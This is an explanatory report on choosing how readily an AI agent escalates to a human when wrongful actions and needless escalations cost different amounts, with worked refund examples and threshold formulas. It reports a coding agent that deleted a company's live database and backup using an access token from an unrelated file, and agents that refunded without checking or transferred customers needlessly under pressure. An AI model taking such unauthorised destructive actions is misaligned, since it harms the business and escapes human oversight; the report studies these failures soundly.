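# Setting the operating point of an AI agent when its errors have unequal costs

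## Two kinds of error in an agent that can act or ask a human

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that takes actions as well as writing text. It acts through tools, which are software functions that its operator connects to the model, such as one that looks up an order, pays out a refund or edits a file. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the surrounding software runs it. Companies already use such agents in customer service. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that handles complaints about cold food, missing items and undelivered orders for a food-delivery platform in seven regions, including Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Hong Kong. The agent reads the order record, follows the company's written procedure, and grants or withholds a refund.

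That agent also has a tool that hands the conversation to a member of staff. Using it is an *escalation*, which means the agent passes the case to a human instead of acting. Agents face this choice even without a special tool for it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that every tool call contains an implicit escalation decision, because an agent that issues a refund or commits a change to a codebase does so without asking anyone. In their model, the agent forms a prediction, estimates its chance of being right, and then implements the prediction or defers to a person, whose time costs something. An agent that never defers repeats its mistakes at scale, but deferring every case would save nobody any work.

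The *launch decision* is a person's approval of an agent before it handles real cases. At the food-delivery platform, a new version must first do at least as well as the current one on a fixed set of simulated conversations. It then serves part of the real traffic alongside GPT-5.4, the OpenAI model that the company wants to replace, and a person approves the release. Whoever approves an agent also approves a setting for how readily it asks for help. This setting is easy to overlook because it may be only a sentence in the agent's instructions.

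### The four outcomes

An agent's *proposal* in a given case is what it would do if it had to act alone. The proposal is either right or wrong, and the agent either acts on it or escalates to a human, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Agent acts | Agent escalates |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposal is right** | Correct action | Unnecessary escalation |
| **Proposal is wrong** | Wrongful action | Useful escalation |

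An agent that can act or ask a human can make two kinds of error. A *wrongful action* is an action the agent takes that turns out to be wrong, such as paying a refund that the policy did not allow, refusing a valid claim, or deleting a file without authority. An *unnecessary escalation* is a case that the agent passes to a human but would have handled correctly itself. Wrongful actions affect the customer or the business, while unnecessary escalations add work for the staff who have to read the cases.

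Refusing a customer's request is an action, and it can be right or wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) includes a grading rule for customer-service agents that counts a violation only when the agent makes a cancellation, deletion or change that the customer did not request or confirm. Declining a cancellation that policy forbids is correct under both that rule and the definition used here. Under the definition used here, it is also an error to decline a cancellation the customer was entitled to.

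Some procedures require certain cases to go to a human, however confident the agent is. Acting alone on such a case is wrong whatever the agent decides, so the case counts as one the agent would get wrong, and escalating it is useful. For a similar reason, Jiang and colleagues treat the share of conversations handed to staff as only a secondary measure, because an appropriate handoff is a correct outcome and a low rate is not good in itself.

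### Both errors in practice

In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) sorted the failures of an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves the customers of a fictional airline or shop under a written policy. Their data combine conversations with real people and simulated customers, and include clear examples of both errors.

The example of a wrongful action comes from the airline. A customer asked to cancel a booking, saying the airline had cancelled the flight. The agent pulled up the reservation, declared it eligible, and asked the customer to confirm. When the customer said yes, it cancelled the trip and refunded $124. The booking was not eligible. The agent had taken the customer's word without checking the flight's status, which it could have done. Asking for confirmation did not prevent the error because the agent asked only the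 customer, who stood to receive the money.

The example of an unnecessary escalation comes from the shop. A customer who had already exchanged an item wanted the price difference on a gift card instead of through PayPal. The agent correctly explained that the shop processes an exchange only once and that the refund method could no longer change. When the customer said this was unfair and asked again, the agent transferred the conversation to a human, although there was nothing left for a human to decide.

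*XYEval* (2026), a study of how agents respond to bad advice from users, includes a similar transcript. A customer demanded compensation for a flight already taken. The agent noted in its reasoning that policy forbade this, but transferred the customer once they insisted on a supervisor. Some businesses would want that transfer because they believe customers who ask for a person should get one. Where the policy makes no such promise, the transfer uses staff time on a settled question. Both transcripts also show that agents can escalate because of pressure from the customer, not only because they doubt the answer.

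Outside benchmarks, wrongful actions can be far more expensive than $124. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a mismatched credential during routine work in a test environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. This erased the company's live database and its backup in nine seconds. Jeremy Crane, the founder, wrote that there was no confirmation step before the deletion. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that Crane held Cursor and Claude responsible, among others, while much of the online reaction blamed Crane.

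### A refund agent with invented numbers

Weighing the two errors against each other requires knowing how often each happens and how much it costs. In a made-up example, a shop's agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month. If it acted on every one, it would get 500 wrong. The *base rate*, the share of all cases the agent would get wrong if it always acted, is therefore 5%.

A base error rate of 5% is fairly good by current measurements. Jiang and colleagues tested each model on 559 simulated conversations and confirmed faults in 4.60% of GPT-5.4's, against 1.97% (11 conversations) for their own model. These rates are conservative because the inspection counted only faults it could confirm, though they include lapses of language and service that cost no refund money. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 models on customer-service cases with written policies. The best,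 Google's Gemini 3.8, scored 94.15 out of 100, and only one other model passed 90. Results can be much worse when real people play the customer. In the 483 such conversations that Kantharuban and Mueller used, the GPT-5.2 agent completed 61% of its tasks, or about 75% after they excluded failures due to the customer or the test software. A shop that has not measured its own base rate should not assume it is 5%.

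Suppose each escalation costs the shop $4 in reviewer time, and each wrongful action costs $60 on average in refunds wrongly paid and customers wrongly refused. Correct actions cost nothing. The *cost ratio* is the cost of a wrongful action divided by the cost of an escalation, or 60 / 4 = 15. The *expected cost* of handling a request is the sum over outcomes of each outcome's probability times its cost. If the agent acts on everything, each request has a 5% chance of a wrongful action, so its expected cost is 0.05 × $60 = $3. If the agent escalates everything, each request costs $4. Over a month of 10,000 requests, the totals are $30,000 and $40,000. The interesting settings are those where the agent acts on some requests and escalates the rest.

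To keep the arithmetic simple for now, suppose also that the human reviewers are perfect. Their *catch rate*, the share of wrong proposals they stop among those they review, is 100%, and they never overturn a correct proposal. Real reviewers probably do worse. Aquino cites a Wharton School study in which people tended to accept an AI system's output with little scrutiny even when it was wrong, and another in which managers reviewed documents less carefully if they believed an "AI employee" had produced them. Neither study looked at refund desks, but there is little reason to think reviewers there behave differently.

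The shop could control how readily the agent escalates with a crude rule, such as sending every refund above $200 to a person. More generally, the agent can estimate the probability that each proposal is right and escalate when that probability falls below a *threshold* set by the shop. The agent never asks if the threshold is zero, and always asks if the threshold is above the highest confidence it ever reports. How well a threshold works depends on *calibration*, which is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated agent is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence.

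Each setting, together with the rates of both errors that follow from it, is an *operating point*. The invented agent has five.

| Setting | Wrong cases escalated (of 500) | Right cases escalated (of 9,500) | Wrongful actions left | Total escalations | Escalation recall | Escalation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (act on everything) | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0% | undefined |
| B | 300 | 190 | 200 | 490 | 60% | 61% |
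| C | 425 | 950 | 75 | 1,375 | 85% | 31% |
| D | 480 | 3,325 | 20 | 3,805 | 96% | 13% |
| E (escalate everything) | 500 | 9,500 | 0 | 10,000 | 100% | 5% |

The last two columns put the errors in relative terms. *Escalation recall* is the share of the agent's would-be errors that it escalates, which at setting B is 300 of 500, or 60%. *Escalation precision* is the share of escalated cases that the agent would have got wrong, which at B is 300 of 490, or 61%. Low recall means many wrongful actions, and low precision means that reviewers spend most of their time on requests the agent would have settled correctly. Precision is undefined at setting A, which escalates nothing. Setting E escalates every request, so its precision falls to the base rate of 5%.

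Going down the table, each further error caught takes more needless reviews. The step from B to C sends reviewers 885 more cases a month, 125 of which the agent would have got wrong. The step from C to D sends them another 2,430, of which the agent would have got only 55 wrong. One would expect this from a confidence score that only partly separates errors from correct answers. Review first catches the errors the agent was unsure about, and the last few are errors it makes with about as much confidence as its correct answers.

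Jiang and colleagues produced something close to setting E by accident. They tried training the model to prefer a corrected reply over its original mistake, and the resulting model handed conversations to a human in the first turn. It passed 15.1% of the simulated cases, compared with 94.1% for the version they deployed. But because it handed conversations over at once, it made few decisions that could be wrong. Its rate of confirmed faults was 1.88%, slightly lower than the deployed version's, so anyone comparing the two on fault rate alone would have chosen it.

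Recall and precision are measures for yes-or-no classifiers, and both depend on which answer counts as "positive". Papers differ on this. When Jiang and colleagues feed results back to the model that screens conversations for faults, they count confirmed failures as positives. Work on confidence scores often counts correct answers as positives, because the score is meant to rise with the chance of being right. From here on, a positive is a case the agent would get wrong. A useful escalation is then a true positive, an unnecessary escalation a false positive, a wrongful action a false negative and a correct action a true negative.

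The choice of which outcome counts as positive matters when comparing published figures. At setting B the agent acts on 9,510 requests a month, 9,310 of them correctly and 200 wrongly. Had it acted on every request, it would have got 9,500 right. Its precision and recall are both 98% if correct answers are the positives, but 61% and 60% if errors are.

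## Why an accuracy figure misleads the people who approve an agent

An agent's *accuracy* is the share of its decisions that are right, and it is often the main number in a request for approval. When an agent can act or escalate to a human, a decision is right if the agent acts on a correct proposal or escalates a wrong one. A wrongful action and an unnecessary escalation lower accuracy by the same amount, but in the refund shop a wrongful action costs $60 and an escalation costs $4. An approver who compares settings by accuracy can therefore choose a setting that costs more than a less accurate one.

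This happens with the refund agent's five settings.

| Setting | Accuracy | F1 | Cost of wrongful actions | Cost of escalations | Total monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (act on everything) | 95.0% | 0 | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| B | 96.1% | 0.61 | $12,000 | $1,960 | $13,960 |
| C | 89.8% | 0.45 | $4,500 | $5,500 | $10,000 |
| D | 66.6% | 0.22 | $1,200 | $15,220 | $16,420 |
| E (escalate everything) | 5.0% | 0.10 | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

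Accuracy and F1, a common score that combines precision and recall, are both highest at B, but cost is lowest at C. C is less accurate than an agent that never asks for help, but it costs the shop a third as much.

Moving a batch of cases from the agent to the reviewers raises accuracy only if the agent would have got more than half of them wrong. The agent would have got 300 of the 490 cases wrong in the step from A to B, but only 125 of the 885 in the step from B to C, so accuracy rises and then falls. The shop still gains from the second step, because it pays $3,540 for the extra reviews and avoids $7,500 in wrongful actions.

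A useful escalation also counts as a full success, although the shop pays a reviewer for it. An agent that escalated exactly the 40% of requests it would get wrong would have an accuracy of 100%, but it would cost $16,000 a month, more than setting C.

When one setting of an agent produces fewer errors of both kinds than another, it has both higher accuracy and lower cost. But moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so accuracy is least reliable for choosing a threshold, which is the decision the approver of an escalation setting has to make.

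### When errors are rare

Setting A scores 95% without any judgement about when to ask, because the base rate is 5%. The same problem arose in weather forecasting in 1884, when J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published an experiment in tornado prediction. He forecast whether there would be a tornado in the next 8 or 16 hours in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. More than 95% of his forecasts were correct.

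*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results of Finley's tornado forecasts into a single table. Of 2,803 forecasts, 100 were for a tornado, and 28 of those came true. Finley missed 23 tornadoes and correctly forecast no tornado 2,680 times, so 2,708 of his forecasts, or 96.6%, were correct. Two months after Finley's paper appeared, G. K. Gilbert pointed out a "serious fallacy" in it. No tornado had occurred on 2,752 of the occasions, so a person who never forecast one would have been right 98.2% of the time.

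Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, gives the counts for Finley's tornado forecasts and calculates that 100 tornado forecasts issued at random would have caught about 2 of the 51 tornadoes, whereas Finley's caught 28. He also notes that a missed tornado generally does more damage than a false alarm. Suppose that a warning always costs the same and always prevents the loss. Finley's 100 warnings would then prevent the losses from 28 tornadoes, so they would be better than issuing no warnings if an unwarned tornado costs more than about 3.6 times as much as a warning. People may not have been able to use the forecasts in this way, though, and Stephenson cautions that skill does not prove usefulness.

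The idea of scoring forecasts by what they are worth is nearly as old as Gilbert's objection. In November 1884 the philosopher C. S. Peirce published a paper in *Science* with a formula for the average profit per forecast. Murphy thinks the paper may be the first mathematical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts.

For AI agents, the problem gets worse as the models improve. If a better model cut the shop's base rate from 5% to 2%, an agent that never asked would score 98%. To beat that accuracy, an escalation setting would still need a precision above 50%, which is harder to reach when there are fewer errors to find.

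### The one cost ratio at which accuracy works

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, give the exact condition under which accuracy correctly measures cost. They judge a classifier by its *regret*, the cost of its decisions minus the cost of perfect decisions. Perfect decisions would still cost the shop $2,000 a month, since reviewers would have to see the 500 requests the agent would get wrong. Each unnecessary escalation adds $4 of regret, and each wrongful action adds $56, because the shop loses $60 but saves the $4 review.

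They then rescale the costs so that an unnecessary escalation costs *c* and a wrongful action costs 1 − *c*. The number *c* is the *cost proportion*, here the cost of an escalation divided by the cost of a wrongful action, so it is the cost ratio turned upside down. For the shop it is 4/60, or about 0.07. Flores and colleagues' result is that

accuracy = 1 − 2 × (regret at *c* = 1/2).

When *c* is 1/2, both kinds of error cost 1/2, so the regret per case is half the error rate. At setting B the agent makes 390 errors in 10,000 cases, which gives an error rate of 3.9%, a regret of 1.95% and an accuracy of 96.1%.

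A cost proportion of 1/2 means that a wrongful action costs twice as much as an escalation. If the shop's wrongful actions cost $8 instead of $60, the monthly totals at A, B and C would be $4,000, $3,560 and $6,100, and ranking the settings by accuracy would put them in the right order, which it does not do at $60. Flores and colleagues give an example from prostate-cancer screening, where needless treatment can cause erectile dysfunction and a missed cancer can kill. Choosing a screening test by accuracy amounts to treating the first harm as half as bad as the second.

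Researchers still rely on accuracy. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the three, accuracy was the most common metric for yes-or-no classifiers, and more than half of the papers used it. The exception was a conference on health.

### When the costs are unknown

An approver may not know the costs, and in that situation there is a real argument for accuracy. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, consider a classifier whose threshold stays fixed while the cost proportion could be anything between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In the terms used here, the loss at a given *c* is

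2 × [*c* × (share of unnecessary escalations) + (1 − *c*) × (share of wrongful actions)].

The factor of 2 only puts the loss on the same scale as an error rate. Over the whole range, *c* and 1 − *c* both average 1/2, so the average loss is the sum of the two shares, which is the error rate, or 1 minus accuracy. This is 1.9% + 2.0% = 3.9% for setting B and 9.5% + 0.75% = 10.25% for setting C. Someone who knew nothing about the costs and could not change the setting later would be right to prefer B.

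A vendor that sells one agent with a locked escalation setting to many kinds of business is roughly in that position, but a shop that approves an agent for its own refunds usually is not. In half of the range, *c* is above 1/2 and a wrongful action costs less than two escalations, which would describe few refund desks. Setting C is cheaper than B only when *c* is below about 0.14, meaning a wrongful action costs more than about seven escalations. Those values are a small part of the range, so they have little influence on the average. But a shop that knows only that a wrongful action costs at least ten escalations can rule out nine-tenths of the range, and C is cheaper than B throughout the rest.

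The argument also holds only if the threshold is fixed. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare two models. At the common default threshold of 0.5, the models' expected losses over the uniform range are 0.510 and 0.375, so the second model is more accurate. When the threshold instead changes with the costs, so that the share of cases flagged equals *c*, the losses are 0.188 and 0.248, and the first model is better. A business that can adjust how readily its agent escalates may therefore reject the better agent if it compares candidates by accuracy at their default settings.

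Accuracy also doesn't predict how much such an adjustment would help. One task in *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark of routine decisions, is to assign a priority to a support ticket. If giving an urgent ticket too low a priority is the costlier error, acting on the probabilities reported by the two most accurate models costs more than taking their top answer, while using the weaker models' probabilities saves money.

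An approver with a rough idea of the costs can work with a range instead of one exact figure. Flores and colleagues average the regret over only the plausible cost proportions. They tried this on models that predict breast cancer, where experts disagree about whether to offer preventive treatment at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One model, which they had tuned for a threshold of 2%, was the worst of four when they averaged over all possible thresholds but the best when they averaged from 1.66% to 3%. Similarly, if the shop believed that a wrongful action cost between 10 and 30 escalations, it could choose C, which has the lowest cost of its five settings everywhere in that range.

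### Equal accuracy, different losses

Two real models can make the same number of errors at different cost. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 15,000 questions. Half of the questions have no proper answer as asked, so the right response is to decline or ask for clarification. Each question had its own cost of error, based on language-model judges who looked at four questions at a time and picked those where a mistake would do the most and the least harm. Rankings by 25 people on a sample of 1,500 agreed with the judges fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. A needless refusal had a fixed cost of 2, on a scale where a right response earns 1.

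Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 both responded correctly to about 71% of the questions, but their cost-weighted scores, out of 1, were 0.67 and 0.75. The difference comes from the kinds of errors they made. Based on the published figures, Haiku gave wrong answers to about 27% of the questions and refused needlessly on about 2%, while MiMo gave wrong answers to about 20% and refused needlessly on about 9%. The more cautious model scores better because this benchmark usually penalizes wrong answers more than refusals. That advantage depends on the size of the penalty for a refusal. The ranking of the 20 models barely changes for penalties between 0.5 and 4, but it changes substantially from 16 upwards, where models that attempt more questions do better.

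Errors of the same kind can also differ in cost. The shop's $60 is an average, and an agent whose wrongful actions were mostly $15 refunds would cost far less than one that made the same number of mistakes on $500 refunds. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an AI buyer chooses between offers worth 100, 99 and 0 to its customer. A buyer that picks the best offer 90% of the time and the worthless one otherwise earns 90 on average, while one that picks the best offer 80% of the time and the one worth 99 otherwise earns 99.8.

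Ning's own experiment separates how often a buyer errs from how much each error costs, though it produced no two buyers with equal accuracy and different losses. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, shopped for subscriptions in a simulated market with two sellers, whose contracts mixed monthly charges, usage fees and credits. In one version, the model wrote out the sums for a calculator, and a simple program then picked the better offer. In the other, the model received the correct total price of each offer and chose for itself. Each version made 7,776 decisions over the same set of offers. The calculator version chose the best option 84.00% of the time and lost an average of 8.22 units per decision, compared with 68.57% and 13.23 units for the other version.

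Accuracy and loss therefore ranked the two versions the same way, but the gap in accuracy makes the difference look larger than it was. The calculator version made about half as many errors, but its average loss per error was higher, at about 51 units compared with 42 for the other version. These figures are each version's average loss divided by its error rate.

The ranking reversed when Ning let the sellers respond. Each seller could choose among three markups and three ways of wording its fees, and Ning worked out which choices would be profitable against each buyer. In the worst stable outcome for customers, they gained 32.92 units with the calculator version and 53.06 with the version that received correct totals. The calculator version's remaining errors made it profitable for sellers to charge more and word their fees less directly. The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the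 evidence for the accuracy gap. When Ning recomputed the outcome on resampled scenarios, the advantage of receiving correct totals ranged from −13 to 34 units, so it could be zero. But a refund agent could plausibly face a similar problem. If customers learned which claims it paid without checking, those claims would become more common, and its accuracy on last month's requests would be a poor guide to next month's losses.

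An accuracy threshold can lead approvers to reject useful agents and approve harmful ones. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, studied software that infers what its teammates know or want and acts on the inference. In the simplest case, if acting on a wrong inference does ℓ times as much harm as acting on a right one does good, the software needs an accuracy above ℓ / (1 + ℓ) to be worth using. That is 50% if the harm equals the benefit and 90% if it is nine times as large, so no single threshold suits every use. In a task where a coordinator assigned jobs to workers, the trained classifiers rarely made the more harmful kind of error, and the accuracy rule rejected useful deployments in 33 of 35 combinations of classifier and harm level. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, the rule approved harmful deployments.

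Part of the trouble in Hanabi was that errors tended to coincide. Suppose two checkers are each right 80% of the time, and a mistake gets through only if both miss it. That happens 4% of the time if their errors are independent and 20% of the time if they always err on the same cases, though each checker's accuracy is 80% either way. Beaumaster and Schrater measured how often three observers running the same model misread a teammate. With GPT-5.4-mini, a single observer was wrong 32% of the time and all three were wrong 16% of the time. With Claude Opus 5.5, those rates were 11% and 9%. If the errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong only 3.4% of the time with the first model and 0.15% with the second. For the same reason, a shop that uses a second copy of its refund agent to check the first could find that both make the same mistakes, however accurate the model is.

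### Which cases were in the test, and how escalations counted

An accuracy figure also depends on the mix of cases in the test. Suppose the shop's staff collect 1,000 difficult requests for the test, and the agent would get half of them wrong. If the agent escalates the same share of the cases it would get right, and the same share of those it would get wrong, as before, its accuracy is 50% at setting A, 79% at B, 87.5% at C and 80.5% at D. Setting C now has the highest accuracy, although only the test has changed.

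The choice between two systems also depends on what each error costs and how common defects are. *The More the Better?* (2026) compares a team of language-model agents with simpler set-ups for reviewing financial memos. The team catches more defects but raises more false alarms. At the defect rate in the test memos, the extra catches and extra alarms break even when a missed defect costs between 0.4 and 1.3 times as much as a false alarm, and the team is worth using above that point. If only 1% to 5% of the material has a defect, the break-even ratio is roughly 10 to 60 times higher.

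Leaving a class of cases out of a test can change how models rank. In Lei and colleagues' benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate of the 20 models on the answerable questions, with 75.0% against 60.8% for the older GPT-5. But it declined only 62% of the questions it should have, while GPT-5 declined 80%. Over all the questions, GPT-5 was slightly more accurate, at 70.2% against 68.7%, and its cost-weighted score was also slightly higher. A test of a refund agent that contained only requests the agent could settle would likewise leave out the cases it should not try to settle. The wording of a policy can also affect accuracy. In *TypedBench*, restating the same rule in different words changed the strongest model's accuracy by 24 points.

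Accuracy also depends on how testers count the cases that the agent escalated. So far an escalation has counted as right only if the agent would have got the case wrong. Testers could instead count every escalation as a failure, because the agent did not finish the job, or as a success, reasoning that a human then settled the case correctly. They could also drop the escalated cases and report accuracy on the rest. These rules give very different figures for the refund agent.

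| Setting | Escalations count as wrong | Escalations dropped | Escalations count as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| B | 93.1% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| C | 85.5% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| D | 61.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| E | 0% | undefined | 100% |

Setting A ranks first if escalations count as wrong, D if testers drop them, and E if they count as right. Under the original rule, B ranked first. Setting C, the cheapest, does not rank first under any of these rules. Counting escalations as wrong also encourages guessing if developers train or select models on the result, because a wrong guess scores no worse than an escalation. Kalai and colleagues made this argument about language models in *Nature* in 2026, and Lei and colleagues start from it.

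Ning shows how much an accuracy figure can depend on the way invalid outputs are counted. The model's output was invalid in 1,075 of the 7,776 calculator decisions, or 13.8%, and the rules of the experiment treated this as a decision to buy nothing. Buying nothing happened to be the best choice in 277 of those cases, so they count as correct in the 84.00% figure. Dropping the invalid outputs would raise the figure to 93.34%, and counting them all as errors would lower it to 80.44%. The success rate of the customer-service agent that Kantharuban and Mueller studied also rose once they left out failures that were not the agent's fault.

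All the percentages for the refund agent come from four counts, one for each possible outcome. Gilbert could show within two months what was wrong with Finley's figure because Finley had printed the number of forecasts and how many came true along with his percentages.

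## The rule for acting or escalating that minimises expected cost

Comparing five ready-made settings showed which was cheapest for the refund shop. A shop that knows the cost of a wrongful action and of a review can also calculate the best threshold directly and apply it to each request.

### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the agent's proposal is right, *W* the cost of a wrongful action and *E* the cost of an escalation. If the agent acts, a right proposal costs nothing and a wrong one costs *W*, so the expected cost of acting is

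*p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × *W* = (1 − *p*) × *W*.

If the agent escalates, the shop pays *E* either way, because a reviewer has to read the case whether or not the proposal was right. Acting is at least as cheap as escalating when (1 − *p*) × *W* ≤ *E*. Dividing by *W* gives 1 − *p* ≤ *E* / *W*, and so the agent should act when

*p* ≥ 1 − *E* / *W*.

The right-hand side is the threshold. The agent should act when its chance of being wrong is at most one divided by the cost ratio, *W* / *E*. If a review costs $4 and a wrongful action costs $60, the highest acceptable chance of being wrong is 1 in 15, or 6.7%, so the threshold is 0.933.

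The same figure explains why setting C had the lowest cost of the five. C sends more requests to review than B does, and the agent would get 14% of those extra requests wrong, so reviewing them lowers the total cost. D sends still more, but the agent would get only 2.3% of the requests it adds wrong, so reviewing those raises the total cost.

The threshold depends heavily on what is at stake. With the review still at $4, three different wrongful-action costs give these results.

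| Cost of a wrongful action | Threshold | Expected cost of acting at *p* = 0.85 | Expected cost of acting at *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 0.733 | $2.25 | $0.75 |
| $60 | 0.933 | $9 | $3 |
| $2,000 | 0.998 | $300 | $100 |

An agent that is 95% sure should settle the $15 and $60 requests itself and escalate the $2,000 one. It should escalate the $2,000 request even if it is 99.5% sure, since acting would still cost $10 on average.

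A single confidence cutoff is therefore wrong for most requests. If the shop applied 0.933 to everything, reviewers would check some $15 requests for which a review costs more than the expected loss from acting. The agent would also act on $2,000 requests at 95% confidence, losing $96 more on average than a review would have cost. Raising the cutoff to 0.998 would stop those losses but send a large share of the small requests to reviewers. How much a single cutoff costs depends on how many requests have a *p* between the cutoff and their own threshold, because the cutoff doesn't change the decision on the others.

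The rule comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, dealt with worn print and noisy scanning devices by weighting each consequence of a decision and minimising the expected total. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, set out the best rule for rejecting a character (declining to identify it) and the general relation between the error and rejection rates. In current notation, a wrong answer costs 1, a rejection costs *c*, and the machine answers only if its most probable answer has a probability above 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the exact probability is not needed. If *c* is 0.2, it matters only whether the probability is above 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

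DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove the modern version of the rule for a language-model agent. If a wrongful action costs *W*, an escalation costs a smaller amount *E*, and the agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated, then 1 − *E* / *W* is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. Their proof considers a small rise in the threshold, which sends the cases just above the old threshold to the reviewer. Each of these cases adds a review cost but removes an expected error cost. The saving is larger than the added cost below 1 − *E* / *W* and smaller above it. The threshold is unique only if some cases lie close to it. For example, an agent that reports confidence of 0.90 or 0.95 but nothing in between makes the same decisions at every threshold in that gap.

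### The full table of costs

So far we have assumed that a correct action costs nothing and that an escalation costs the same whether or not the agent was right. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives each of the four outcomes its own cost in a *cost matrix*. The matrix for the refund shop is as follows.

| | Proposal is right | Proposal is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts** | $0 | $60 |
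| **Agent escalates** | $4 | $4 |

Escalating a right proposal wastes $4 compared with acting on it. Escalating a wrong one saves $60 − $4 = $56. The agent should act when the expected waste, *p* × $4, is at least as large as the expected saving, (1 − *p*) × $56. For any matrix, this works out as

threshold = saving / (saving + waste),

which is 56 / 60 = 0.933 here, as before.

Only the two differences affect the decision. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) shows that adding a constant to a column does not change the decision. If every invalid claim cost the shop $10 in postage no matter who handled it, both entries in the column for wrong proposals would rise by $10 and the threshold would stay at 0.933. Changing only one entry in a column does move the threshold. If customers whose correct refund waits for a reviewer cost the shop another $2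 in complaints, the waste rises to $6 and the threshold falls to 56 / 62, or 0.90. Reviewers who miss errors also lower the threshold, because escalating a wrong proposal then saves less.

Elkan's "reasonableness" conditions require that a wrong decision always cost more than the right one in the same situation. For the shop, escalating a right proposal must cost more than acting on it, and acting on a wrong proposal must cost more than escalating it. If only one condition holds, the best choice no longer depends on the probability that the proposal is right. A $3 refund that costs $4 to review fails the condition for wrong proposals, so the agent should act. If acting on a right proposal cost as much as having it reviewed, the shop should escalate everything.

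Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A matrix published with a set of German loan data assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to turning away someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the other two outcomes. Turning someone away leaves the bank with the same amount of money whether or not they would have repaid, so the 1 is forgone profit, whereas the 5 is an actual loss. A consistent matrix would record a gain of 1 for each repaid loan, a loss of 5 for each default and 0 for each refusal. With one customer of each of the four kinds, the bank would lose 4, and with four repaid loans it would gain 4, a difference of 8. Under the published matrix, the difference is 6.

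This mistake distorts totals for different groups of customers, but it doesn't change the threshold, because the correction subtracts 1 from both entries in a column. The refund shop could easily change the threshold by entering $0 for a useful escalation, on the reasoning that nothing went wrong, while leaving the wrongful action at $60. The saving would then appear to be $60, and the threshold would be 60 / 64, or 0.938. For a $15 wrongful action, the same mistake raises the threshold from 0.733 to 0.789, and reviewers get requests that the agent should have settled.

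### Stakes that vary from case to case

Elkan's example of varying costs is a card company that approves or refuses payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, refusing a legitimate one costs $20, approving a fraudulent one costs its full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. Under the formula, the company should approve a $50 payment if the probability that it is legitimate is at least 0.77, and a $1,000 payment only if it is at least 0.96. The threshold levels off at about 0.98 for very large payments because the company's commission also grows with the amount.

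*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) derives a simpler rule for banks. Investigating a transfer costs a fixed sum whether or not it is fraudulent, and missing a fraud costs the amount transferred. The bank should therefore investigate when the probability of fraud is above the cost of investigating divided by the amount transferred. If an investigation costs €10, the bank should investigate a €1,000 transfer if the probability of fraud is above 1%. At 10%, letting the transfer through would lose €100 on average, so the bank should investigate it even though it is probably legitimate.

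A refund agent can use the same calculation, with *W* as the amount of the refund plus any other cost of the mistake. A rule that sends every refund above $200 to a person ignores the agent's confidence. If the amount is the only cost of a mistake, this rule is right for an agent that is wrong in exactly 2% of requests of every kind, since 2% of $200 is $4. If such an agent were wrong in 5% of requests, the threshold should be $80. The $200 rule escalates a clear $300 request and lets the agent handle a doubtful $30 one.

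The cost of a review can also vary. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that depends on the case. If a damage claim needs a specialist review costing $40 and a wrongful action costs $60, escalating is worthwhile only when the agent is less than one-third sure that its action is right.

### More than two options

Besides acting or escalating, an agent can often ask the customer a question, request confirmation, look something up, or take a smaller step first. The rule is still to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. The agent can ignore any option that costs at least as much as another both when the proposal is right and when it is wrong.

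*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes an early application, a Microsoft Research assistant called LookOut. LookOut read a user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Asking is less annoying than an unwanted appointment, but less helpful than going ahead when the user does want one. Asking is therefore best at middling probabilities, so the rule needs two thresholds instead of one, the first between doing nothing and asking and the second between asking and acting.

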